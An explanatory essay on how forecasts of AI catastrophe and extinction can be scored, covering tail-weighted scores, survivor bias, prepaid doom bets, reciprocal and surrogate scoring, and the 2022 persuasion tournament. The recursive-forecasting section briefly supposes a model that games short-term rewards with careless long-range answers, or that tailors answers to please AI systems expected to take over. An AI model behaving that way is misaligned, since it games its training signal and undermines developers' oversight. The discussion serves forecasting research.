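The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Scoring only those cases makes a proper score improper, because forecasters then do best by reporting what they would expect if they already knew a disaster had happened. On a yes-or-no question, they would answer 100%. The threshold-weighted score ranks the forecasters correctly, though it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one.

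Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. The distortion is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as AI disasters presumably are. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even well-calibrated forecasts will look too low if someone selects cases for their extreme outcomes. Selecting cases by forecast is safe, for example by checking every time someone gave a disaster at least a 20% chance.

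Keeping every case doesn't help much if no disaster has happened yet. Lerch and colleagues show that when no observation passes the threshold, the forecast that gave the tail less probability always does better on a score that counts only the tail. In one experiment, they drew samples of 100 from a fat-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts, a bell curve and an equal blend of that curve with the true distribution. The blend was the better forecast, but as they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted CRPS rated the bell curve higher increasingly often. A panel that scored AI forecasters only on damage above $1 trillion would now give the top rank to whoever was most confident that such damage wouldn't happen.

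### Why average scores can't identify a tail

More data would eventually correct that ranking, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate one kind of tail from another. They assume that expected scores are finite and that the set of possible forecasts includes every mixture of its members, such as 99% of one distribution and 1% of another. The set must also include a distribution with a fatter tail than the true one, meaning that its chance of exceeding a threshold, divided by the true distribution's chance, grows without limit as the threshold rises. Under these conditions, some forecasts with the wrong tail have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score.

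The proof is short. Let *G* be the true distribution and *F* the one with the fatter tail. Mix a small share λ of *F* into *G* to make a forecast *M*, and write *S*(*A*, *B*) for the expected score of forecast *A* when outcomes follow *B*. Since the rule is proper, *M* must have the best expected score when outcomes follow *M*. Brehmer and Strokorb derive from this that

*S*(*M*, *G*) − *S*(*G*, *G*) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [*S*(*G*, *F*) − *S*(*F*, *F*)].

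The bracketed term is fixed, so the gap goes to zero as λ does. But the mixture has the fatter tail for any λ above zero, because far enough into the tail, almost all of its probability comes from *F*.

For example, suppose damage from AI incidents above $1 million follows a power law with a tail index of 2, so the average incident costs $2 million. One forecaster predicts this distribution exactly. Another gives it 99% weight and gives the other 1% to a power law with an index of 0.9, which makes the predicted average infinite. On the logarithmic scale, the first forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.109, and the second's is worse by 0.000005. The first forecaster would need about 155,000 incidents to build a lead of two standard errors.

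*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) had already proved this for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended the result to all proper rules with finite expected scores. Asking forecasters for the tail index directly doesn't avoid the problem. The index of a mixture jumps to that of the component with the heaviest tail, while expected scores change smoothly, and Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function can make the true index the uniquely best answer. In machine learning, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists the problem among the limits of comparing models by their average scores.

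How much this matters in practice depends on the largest possible loss. If damage can't exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the forecaster in the example expects an average loss of $2.5 million when the true average is $2 million, a difference that would change few decisions. But if the 1% share has a tail index of 0.3, the expected loss is $5.7 billion even with that limit, and it would still take about 9,500 incidents to expose the error.

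Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that decision makers often need something less extreme than the tail index, such as a high percentile or the expected shortfall, the average loss beyond some percentile. Scoring rules exist for percentiles, and for expected shortfall if forecasters also report the percentile where it starts. These measures suit insurers with data on many losses better than anyone estimating losses from a first trillion-dollar AI disaster.

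### What extreme value theory needs

Extreme value theory, which Taleb and colleagues preferred to tournaments, estimates the tail from past events without scoring anyone. Its central result concerns the largest value in a sample. If, as samples grow, that value settles into a stable pattern after rescaling, the pattern must belong to a single family of distributions:

exp(−(1 + γ*x*)^(−1/γ)).

The number γ gives the type of tail. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/γ. If it is zero, large values become rare much faster, as they do for the bell curve. If it is negative, there is a maximum possible value. A statistician who knows γ can extrapolate from large events to larger ones that nobody has seen. Taleb argues that the behaviour of extremes can be stable even when the average is useless, and mentions that the Netherlands designs its dams around the behaviour of the highest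 sea levels and ignores the average.

The method needs a record of many separate events, each with a measured size and with no large ones missing, from a process that hasn't changed too much. The standard error of the usual estimate of the tail index is about the index divided by the square root of the number of large events. If the true index is 1, a record of 25 large events gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4 at two standard errors, which is too wide to show whether the average is finite. Narrowing the range to 0.9 to 1.1 takes 400 large events.

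AI incident records don't meet these requirements. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into categories, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The categories are useful for following trends, but they can't go into the formula. The FBI's cybercrime figures are in dollars, but they are annual totals for crimes of every kind, with or without AI. They also doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the process is far from stable. Records of wars and pandemics come much closer to meeting the requirements, which is why Cirillo and Taleb could estimate the tails of those distributions.

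### How AI panels and platforms score distributions

The expert panel grades each percentile with a penalty called pinball loss. If the outcome is above a forecaster's 75th percentile, each dollar of error adds three times as much to the penalty as it would if the outcome were below. For the 25th percentile the ratio is reversed, and for the median errors in either direction count equally. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true percentiles. Averaging the penalty over every percentile from 0 to 100 would give half the CRPS.

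But the panel scores only the three percentiles it asks for. Two people who give the same three figures for cybercrime losses always get the same score, even if one thinks $300 billion is a serious possibility and the other thinks it's absurd. The panel's published curves extend beyond the 75th percentile, but no forecaster gave figures for that range, and the panel won't score it.

Metaculus asks forecasters for a whole probability curve between a lower and an upper bound. It scores the forecast by the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome, called the probability density, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This score ignores how close the rest of the curve was to the outcome. Metaculus considered scores that use the entire distribution and acknowledged their advantage of rewarding near misses.

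To prevent extreme scores, Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every curve. This hides most disagreements in the tail. If one forecaster gives the outcome a density of 0.001 and another gives 0.00001, their log scores would differ by 4.6 without the addition, but differ by only 0.09 with it.

Scoring by density also lets forecasters raise their scores on questions with only whole-number answers by submitting curves with a spike at each whole number. This weakness became apparent in a tournament for forecasting bots that Metaculus ran in early 2026. About 31% of the tournament's questions were numeric and 56% were yes-or-no, much like the site as a whole. The affected questions included how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Metaculus called a spiked curve a "porcupine distribution" and converted such questions to a format that scores the probability of each number.

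### The lump at extinction

Unlike cybercrime losses, deaths from AI have a definite maximum, the world's population, which would be reached only in extinction. Smooth curves such as the gamma distribution give zero probability to any single value, so a forecaster who thinks extinction is possible has to assign that maximum its own probability.

In 2022, superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity and 0.38% that it would cause human extinction. As the threshold rises from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone, the probability that AI deaths exceed it falls from 2.13% but stays at or above 0.38%, then drops straight to zero.

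Percentiles are a poor way to find this lump. For a forecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% probability, the lump begins just above the 99.6th percentile, and the three percentiles the panel normally requests would almost certainly all be far below that. The organiser has to ask about extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey therefore used percentiles for cybercrime and yes-or-no thresholds for catastrophe.

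Scoring also treats the lump of probability on extinction separately. At thresholds just below the ceiling, the squared gap in the CRPS is the Brier score for "Will humanity go extinct?", because extinction is practically the only way to exceed them. Similarly, when an outcome falls outside a question's range, Metaculus scores the probability placed there as the answer to a yes-or-no question. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, it accepts no forecast below 0.1%, which is above the superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction by 2050. Even when forecasters give a whole distribution, their extinction forecast is therefore still a small probability on a binary question.

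One could try to derive the lump at extinction from the rest of the curve. If deaths follow a power law and any toll larger than the population counts as extinction, the superforecasters' two figures imply a tail index of about 0.75. The AI experts' 12% and 3% imply about 0.6, close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 0.63 for wars, but the match is probably a coincidence. A war or a pandemic tends to slow down as the survivors become fewer and more scattered, and a power law fitted to smaller disasters doesn't show whether the last few thousand people would die. That depends on the cause, such as whether an AI system was hunting for survivors.

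Asking about both catastrophe and extinction helps locate the disagreement. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios are approximate because the figures are medians, but most of the eightfold gap on extinction seems to come from the nearly sixfold gap on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

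## Questions that may never be resolved

In practice, organisers can score an extinction question only if the answer is no, because extinction would leave nobody, or at most the few thousand people that the tournament definition allows. This removes the incentive for honesty that proper scoring rules provide. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not raise this problem, because billions of people would survive to score the forecasts.

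### Scores that only survivors receive

Let *q* be the probability of extinction that a forecaster believes and *p* the one they report. Under the Brier score they would normally expect a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to impose the first part, so the expected penalty is only

(1 − *q*)*p*².

If forecasts are scored only when humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier penalty of (1 − *q*)*p*² or a log penalty of −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Both are smallest when *p* is zero, so anyone who isn't certain of extinction does best by reporting zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports that expects a Brier penalty of 0.009 or a log penalty of 0.095, while reporting zero carries no penalty under either rule.

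No other formula can fix this. Let *f*(*p*) be any reward that survivors receive for having reported *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is *q* expects (1 − *q*)*f*(*p*), which is largest when *f*(*p*) is largest, whatever *q* is. Someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 90% therefore have the same best report. The score gives neither of them an incentive to be honest, though forecasters may still answer honestly out of pride or public spirit.

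Prediction markets have the same problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. A trader who buys it for 3 cents loses that money if humanity survives and can't collect the dollar if it doesn't. The contract is a bad purchase at any price, even for someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely, unless they hope to resell it for more. A price close to zero would therefore not be evidence that the risk is small.

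Distant resolution dates weaken incentives even when people will survive to be paid. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 2100 is worth about $27 today, and the average of 10 cents that a forecaster could earn by correcting a forecast from 0.01% to 1% shrinks to about a quarter of a cent. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) argues that nobody will tie up money in a market for eighty years, because even doubling it over that time would be a bad investment. Doubling money in eighty years is a return of about 0.9% a year. A trader who knows that a contract selling for 50 cents is worth 52 has even less reason to wait.

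### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the pessimist receives the money first. The pessimist collects a premium now and repays it, with something extra, if the disaster doesn't happen. Econlib (2012), an economics site, called such a contract an "uninsurance policy".

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

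What the bet implies about their beliefs depends on the interest rate. Suppose money elsewhere earns a real rate *r*, meaning a rate after inflation. Over the 13 years of the bet, Caplan's $100 would grow to 100(1 + *r*)^13. If the probability of doom is *q*, the bet returns an average of 200(1 − *q*). The two amounts are equal when

*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Real interest rate | What $100 would become in 13 years | Probability of doom at which the bet breaks even |
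|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About 0% |

The last column gives the break-even probability, below which Caplan gains on average and above which Yudkowsky does. At 5.5% interest, the bet would be a poor deal even for someone certain that the world will survive, and Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level. A 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs wouldn't pay if the world survived would lower the break-even probability at 2% interest from 35% to 19%.

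Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is weak evidence of what he believed. He wrote under Caplan's post that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, on a Go match and the US election, while Caplan kept winning. He was joking about using Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that nine years later, Greg Colburn became the second person to accept such terms. Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. That would be a real return of more than 19% a year over less than four years. At 2% interest, the break-even probability of the world ending before then is about 46%.

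The 2017 agreement also shows how much wording an extinction question needs. If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, Caplan wins. A few thousand people in Antarctica would be enough for him to win, though the 2022 tournament would have counted so few survivors as extinction. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if they merely build one and release it. If the situation is ambiguous, a third party decides, based mainly on what has happened to the resources in space that humanity might have used. If everything looks normal, the world counts as intact, even though an AI might be deceiving everyone.

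Most of these clauses can't affect who gets paid. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect his winnings in any of those cases. Financially, a prepaid bet on AI is a bet on anything that could prevent repayment, including nuclear war and the borrower's bankruptcy.

### Why an ordinary loan does the same

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. He thought it differed only in its publicity. *Loans are bets on doom*, a blog post on iter.ca, shows that receiving $100 now and paying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at 7.18% with all the interest due at the end.

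Someone who expects an AI catastrophe should borrow from whichever lender charges the lowest interest rate, which may be a bank that has never considered the risk. The rate will depend on the supply of savings and the borrower's credit, and very little on anyone's view of AI.

Caplan uses the same fact against the pessimists. In 2026 he wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. His argument works only against extreme pessimists. If there is a 10% chance that the world will end within ten years, a loan is worth taking if its annual interest rate is up to about one percentage point above what the money could safely earn. Many borrowers already pay a larger margin. At a 90% chance, the acceptable margin rises to about 26 points, and a person who believed that and had no debts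 would need to explain why they weren't borrowing.

Interest rates can't help settle which of the probabilities in the 2022 tournament is more accurate. If the risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify an annual interest rate about 0.005 percentage points higher, and the experts' 3% a rate about 0.04 points higher, a difference too small to detect in any loan market.

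An organiser could go further and pay a whole scoring rule in advance. Each forecaster who reports *p* receives *p* − *p*²/2 now and hands back *p* if the world survives. The expected gain is

*p* − *p*²/2 − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q*²/2 − (*p* − *q*)²/2,

which is largest when *p* equals *q*. This is half the Brier score with the payments rearranged. The organiser pays everyone as if extinction had happened, and survivors return the difference. The rule is proper, and it produces a specific probability, which a single bet doesn't.

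Paying forecasters an advance that survivors later repay also requires exactly the right interest rate. The repayment has to grow over time, or forecasters will treat the advance as a cheap loan and exaggerate the risk to get a larger one. Suppose the organiser charges 3% until 2100 but a forecaster discounts the future at 4%. The repayment then seems to the forecaster only half as large as it should be, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible does best by reporting a 51% chance of it. Even a mismatch of a hundredth of a percentage point would move that person's best report from zero to about 0.7%, which is more than the superforecasters' estimate.

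### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to score forecasts without using the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed recruiting forecasters with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Every member gives a forecast, and the organiser scores it by its squared distance from the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster says 1% and the other team's median is 3%, the penalty is (0.01 − 0.03)², or 0.0004. The score doesn't depend on whether extinction happens, so the organiser can score the forecasts and pay the prizes the same day.

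Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts could reward conformity. John Maynard Keynes illustrated this problem in the 1930s with an imaginary beauty contest in which the winners are those who pick the faces that other entrants pick. Karger and Monrad's team responds with an argument about equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecast.

In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches loses the prize. But if Anna always does the careful modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, they can win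 only by doing it too and saying 500 million. However many forecasters take part, knowing that one of them always does the careful work is enough to rule out the equilibria at zero and 100 million.

This assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer, as Karger and colleagues openly state. That is reasonable for a question that careful modelling can settle. But on extinction from AI, a forecaster could do all the reading and still not know whether another would end up near the superforecasters' figure or the experts'.

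### When everyone predicts the same mistake

Karger and colleagues also offer a formal model in which each forecaster sees a noisy but unbiased signal, *s*, of the right answer. Forecasters care both about being right (weight *a*) and about being close to the average forecast (weight *b*, which grows with the prize). Their best forecast is a weighted average of what they think is true and what they think others will say. Forecasters in the model know only their own signals, so *s* is their best guess of both quantities and they report it honestly.

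Real forecasters usually have a starting view in common. Call it *m*, and suppose that each person's honest estimate lies a fraction *w* of the way from *m* to their own signal. Solving the model again with this change, the equilibrium forecast is

*m* + *k*(*s* − *m*), where *k* = *aw* / (*a* + *b* − *bw*).

If there is no shared view, *w* and *k* are both 1, and forecasters are honest, as before. Otherwise *k* is smaller than *w*, and everyone reports a forecast closer to the initial shared view than their honest one. Suppose the conventional estimate of extinction is 1%, and a forecaster's own evidence, taken alone, points to 5%. If *w* is one half, the honest forecast is 3%.

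| Weight on matching others, compared with being right | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Equal | 2.3% |
| Nine times as much | 1.4% |
| Matching others is all that counts | 1% |

If everybody's evidence pointed to 5%, the two teams would still agree closely on a figure that was much too low. A larger prize makes this worse. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes because they encourage effort, and in a model with no shared view they don't have this drawback. When forecasters do share a view, the organiser has to trade effort against conformity. Karger and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that rewarding two people for agreeing elicits what is common knowledge between them.

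Karger and colleagues discuss several ways that forecasters might misreport their beliefs. For example, a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics would score best by copying their optimism. They propose using only forecasters with well-calibrated records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased. But those records come from short-run questions, and a forecaster can trust the others on elections while still thinking they are wrong about AI.

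A forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it, because the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Sharing doesn't help when an AI company's employee has seen alarming results and isn't allowed to discuss them. The suggested defences against collusion between teams are anonymity and using more than two teams. According to Astral Codex Ten, these probably wouldn't stop a dedicated cheat, but people can cheat in any tournament and most tournaments work well enough anyway.

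### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method reduces accuracy by trying it on questions that could be resolved. In early June 2021 they asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants gave five percentiles for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave contradictory answers.

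The first group knew nobody would score them. The second group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy, which the instructions described as a Brier score. The third competed for the same prizes, but the winners would be those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters also took part, with prizes for accuracy. The table gives median errors relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative numbers are better.

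| Group | Participants | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as accuracy scoring on the middle forecast, and both clearly beat no scoring. It did slightly worse than accuracy scoring on all five percentiles combined, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time. That second result may be weak evidence about accuracy, because the measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. This favours people who bunch their percentiles together, even if they are less sure than such a narrow range implies. For Indian cases, the reciprocal group's typical range was wider, at 65,000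 to 197,000, compared with 74,000 to 158,000 for the accuracy group.

The experiment shows that people work about as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict actual outcomes. It doesn't test what happens when the panel's forecasts can't be checked against outcomes either. The superforecasters on this panel were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within four weeks, and every participant had a link to past data. On extinction questions, each team tries to predict the forecasts of another team, which is trying to predict the first team's forecasts.

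The second experiment was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams worked for two weeks without contact and ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They thought the best bundle would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

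Nobody can check those effects, because the government didn't carry out the policies as described. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Ordinary forecasters made similar mistakes that summer, so reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause the error, but it didn't prevent it either.

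Agreement on the ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Later studies supported parts of it, such as the low rankings of contact tracing and of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters might match a leading study simply because they all knew it was the leading study and copied its results.

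In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. That difference is negligible compared with the eightfold disagreement about AI extinction, though the survey can't detect mistaken beliefs that everyone shared.

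Karger and colleagues, who proposed reciprocal scoring for existential risk in 2022, called predictions of other people's judgments a "silver standard", to be trusted only so far as they reduce noise and bias or help predict things that can be observed. They wanted organisers to ask each long-run question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast, so that forecasters get feedback within days. Used this way, reciprocal scoring can reward careful work on extinction questions and expose people who misunderstand their opponents, but it can't show which team is right. In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but that could reflect either skill or a better sense of the consensus.

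### Correcting for the errors of other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score each person's report by comparing it with other people's. Some are designed to avoid rewarding conformity. In choice-matching, a respondent picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The respondent's score depends partly on how well the people who picked the same answer predicted the overall responses. Under certain assumptions, respondents score best by picking the answer they believe, even if it is unpopular.

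Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, set out to recover the score each forecaster would have received from the true outcome. Suppose an organiser has an unreliable witness to an event. If the event happened, the witness says no with probability *u*, and if it didn't, the witness says yes with probability *v*. Let *S*₁ and *S*₀ be the scores a forecast would receive for a true yes and a true no. The organiser awards

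(1 − *v*)*S*₁ − *uS*₀, divided by 1 − *u* − *v*, if the witness says yes

(1 − *u*)*S*₀ − *vS*₁, divided by 1 − *u* − *v*, if the witness says no.

A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. For a witness with *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1, the formulas give a score of −0.024 when the witness says yes and 0.547 when the witness says no. If the event happened, the average is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, the same score as if the true outcome were known. If it didn't happen, the same calculation gives 0.49. Because the witness's errors cancel on average, forecasters again get their best expected score by reporting honestly.

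The witness is another forecaster, chosen at random. If that person's forecast was 70%, the organiser draws a yes with probability 70%. To estimate *u* and *v*, the organiser counts how often one witness says yes, how often two witnesses both say yes, and how often three all say yes. These frequencies give three equations, which the organiser solves for *u*, *v* and the share of events that happen. The organiser also needs one outside fact, which is whether more or less than half of the events happen. Without it, the method couldn't distinguish honest forecasters from forecasters who all reported the opposite of what they believed.

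Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known, including several from geopolitical tournaments. The method's scores, computed without those outcomes, had a correlation above 0.8 with forecasters' true Brier scores in nine of the sets. None of four rival methods reached that level in more than six.

The method needs many similar, independent questions, and witnesses whose errors are independent given the true answer. Extinction from AI is a single question on which forecasters read the same arguments. If they all make the same mistakes, the three witnesses always agree and the equations give *u* = *v* = 0, which means perfect accuracy even though the witnesses share an error.

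Tiny probabilities cause a second problem. If forecasters give an average probability of 2% to disasters that happen and 0.9% to those that don't, then *u* is 0.98, *v* is 0.009, and the formulas divide by 0.011, which magnifies random fluctuations about 90 times. Surrogate scoring could help identify good forecasters on a large set of ordinary AI questions whose answers are slow to arrive, but it can't determine who is right about extinction.

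### Chains of forecasts

If a question won't resolve until a date as distant as 2100, forecasters can instead predict a later forecast. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of markets at five-year intervals. In 2095, traders would bet on the actual outcome in 2100. In 2090, they would bet on the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to today, when traders would bet on a price only a few years away. An ordinary long-running market works a little like this, since traders can sell whenever they want, but separate markets can magnify small differences in price. A trader who thinks the price will rise from 50 to 52 cents could bet that it will end up between 50 and 55, and perhaps double the stake in five years.

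Such a chain can preserve honesty. Let *q* be a forecaster's belief today. On average, a rational forecaster expects their later belief to equal today's, since if they expected it to be higher they would already have raised it. If a squared penalty compares today's report *p* with an honest forecast made next year, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + the variance of next year's forecast.

The forecaster can't change the variance, so reporting *q* is best. The argument starts at the last step, where forecasters are honest because they are scored against the real outcome. Forecasters one step earlier are honest because they are scored against those honest forecasts, and so on back to the present.

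In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun applies the idea to AI forecasters. Developers usually reward a model soon after it answers. A model that seeks only such rewards might reason carefully about next month, because developers can check those forecasts, but answer longer-range questions with reasoning that is impressive but careless. In Arun's example, the developers want a forecast in August of an election in November. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the winner. Developers reward each of the first two answers when the next one arrives, and the October answer when the votes are in. The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in which a system trains its earlier estimates on its later ones.

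Arun calls the final comparison with a real outcome essential, because without it the model could give any forecast as long as its later ones agreed. A consistent bias is dangerous too. If a forecaster adds half a percentage point at each of 15 steps, the first forecast is off by 7.5 points. Training can correct this by penalizing each forecast that differs from the next, but the developers have to wait for the later forecasts. Forecasts can also cause what they predict. Arun imagines AI companies speeding up because they see a forecast that their competitors will.

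If each forecast of extinction is scored against the next one, and the last against the outcome, extinction prevents the final comparison. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% in each of 15 five-year periods, or 14% in total. The forecaster at the start of the last period is scored only if humanity survives it, so the best report is zero. The previous forecaster is scored only if there is a next forecast, which will be zero, so zero is again the best report. The same reasoning applies to every earlier forecast, back to today's. Each step leaves out the risk in its own period, so today's forecast leaves out the whole 14%.

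An AI takeover that people survive would also break the chain. Arun points out that a model might predict that hostile AI systems will control its rewards afterwards, and so give the answers those systems would reward. The proposal therefore recommends recursive forecasting mainly for events that developers confidently expect to resolve well before any takeover. The chain could instead end at a measurable warning sign, such as the first failures of the safeguards that keep AI systems under control, if it comes while developers still control the rewards. Forecasts could then be scored against a real outcome, but they would be forecasts of the warning sign rather than the takeover.

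## What a short-run track record says about long-run risk

If nobody can score a forecast of extinction, people who believe one usually do so because of the forecaster's record on other questions. When someone who forecast elections and bond yields well puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, readers take that figure more seriously than they would a stranger's. Much of the case for relying on binary accuracy in this field depends on this inference from resolved questions to unresolved ones. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) argues that replacing the usual experts with forecasters is worth the political downsides only if the methods that improve judgment "generalize to other areas".

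Inferring long-run accuracy from a good short-run record requires several assumptions. The record must come from skill rather than luck. That skill must carry over from politics and economics to AI, from months to decades, and from events of middling probability to events whose probability may be a small fraction of 1%. Forecasters must take as much care over questions that won't be scored as over those that will. Track records can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides' records differ.

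The IARPA tournaments support the first premise well. Philip Tetlock's team picked the top 2% of its volunteers as superforecasters, and this group kept its lead in later years. Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about humanity's future.

### Four months of argument

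The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams to debate the questions. Later they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the participants debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Besides the rewards for predicting one another's forecasts, participants could earn bonuses for persuasive written explanations.

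Hadshar reports the final median forecasts for AI shown in the table. The last two rows cover the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (about 30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
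| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100. For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences in general outlook, since knowledge of machine learning wouldn't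 make anyone more worried about nuclear war.

The people who best predicted other people's forecasts gave low estimates of risk, and those estimates would deserve more weight if this skill were correlated with accuracy about 2100. Hadshar mentions evidence that it is correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. This advantage may only reflect that superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together. The sample also included only five expert predictors.

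Karger and colleagues write that it would be puzzling for so few participants to change their minds if they were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who treat a well-informed person's disagreement as evidence and revise their own probabilities. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when the results were less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. If that explanation is right, forecasters are less careful when they are unlikely to be proved wrong, and the inference from short-run records loses one of its premises. However, the same pattern of forecasts would appear if these proponents had careful reasons to expect the danger to arrive only with much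 more capable systems.

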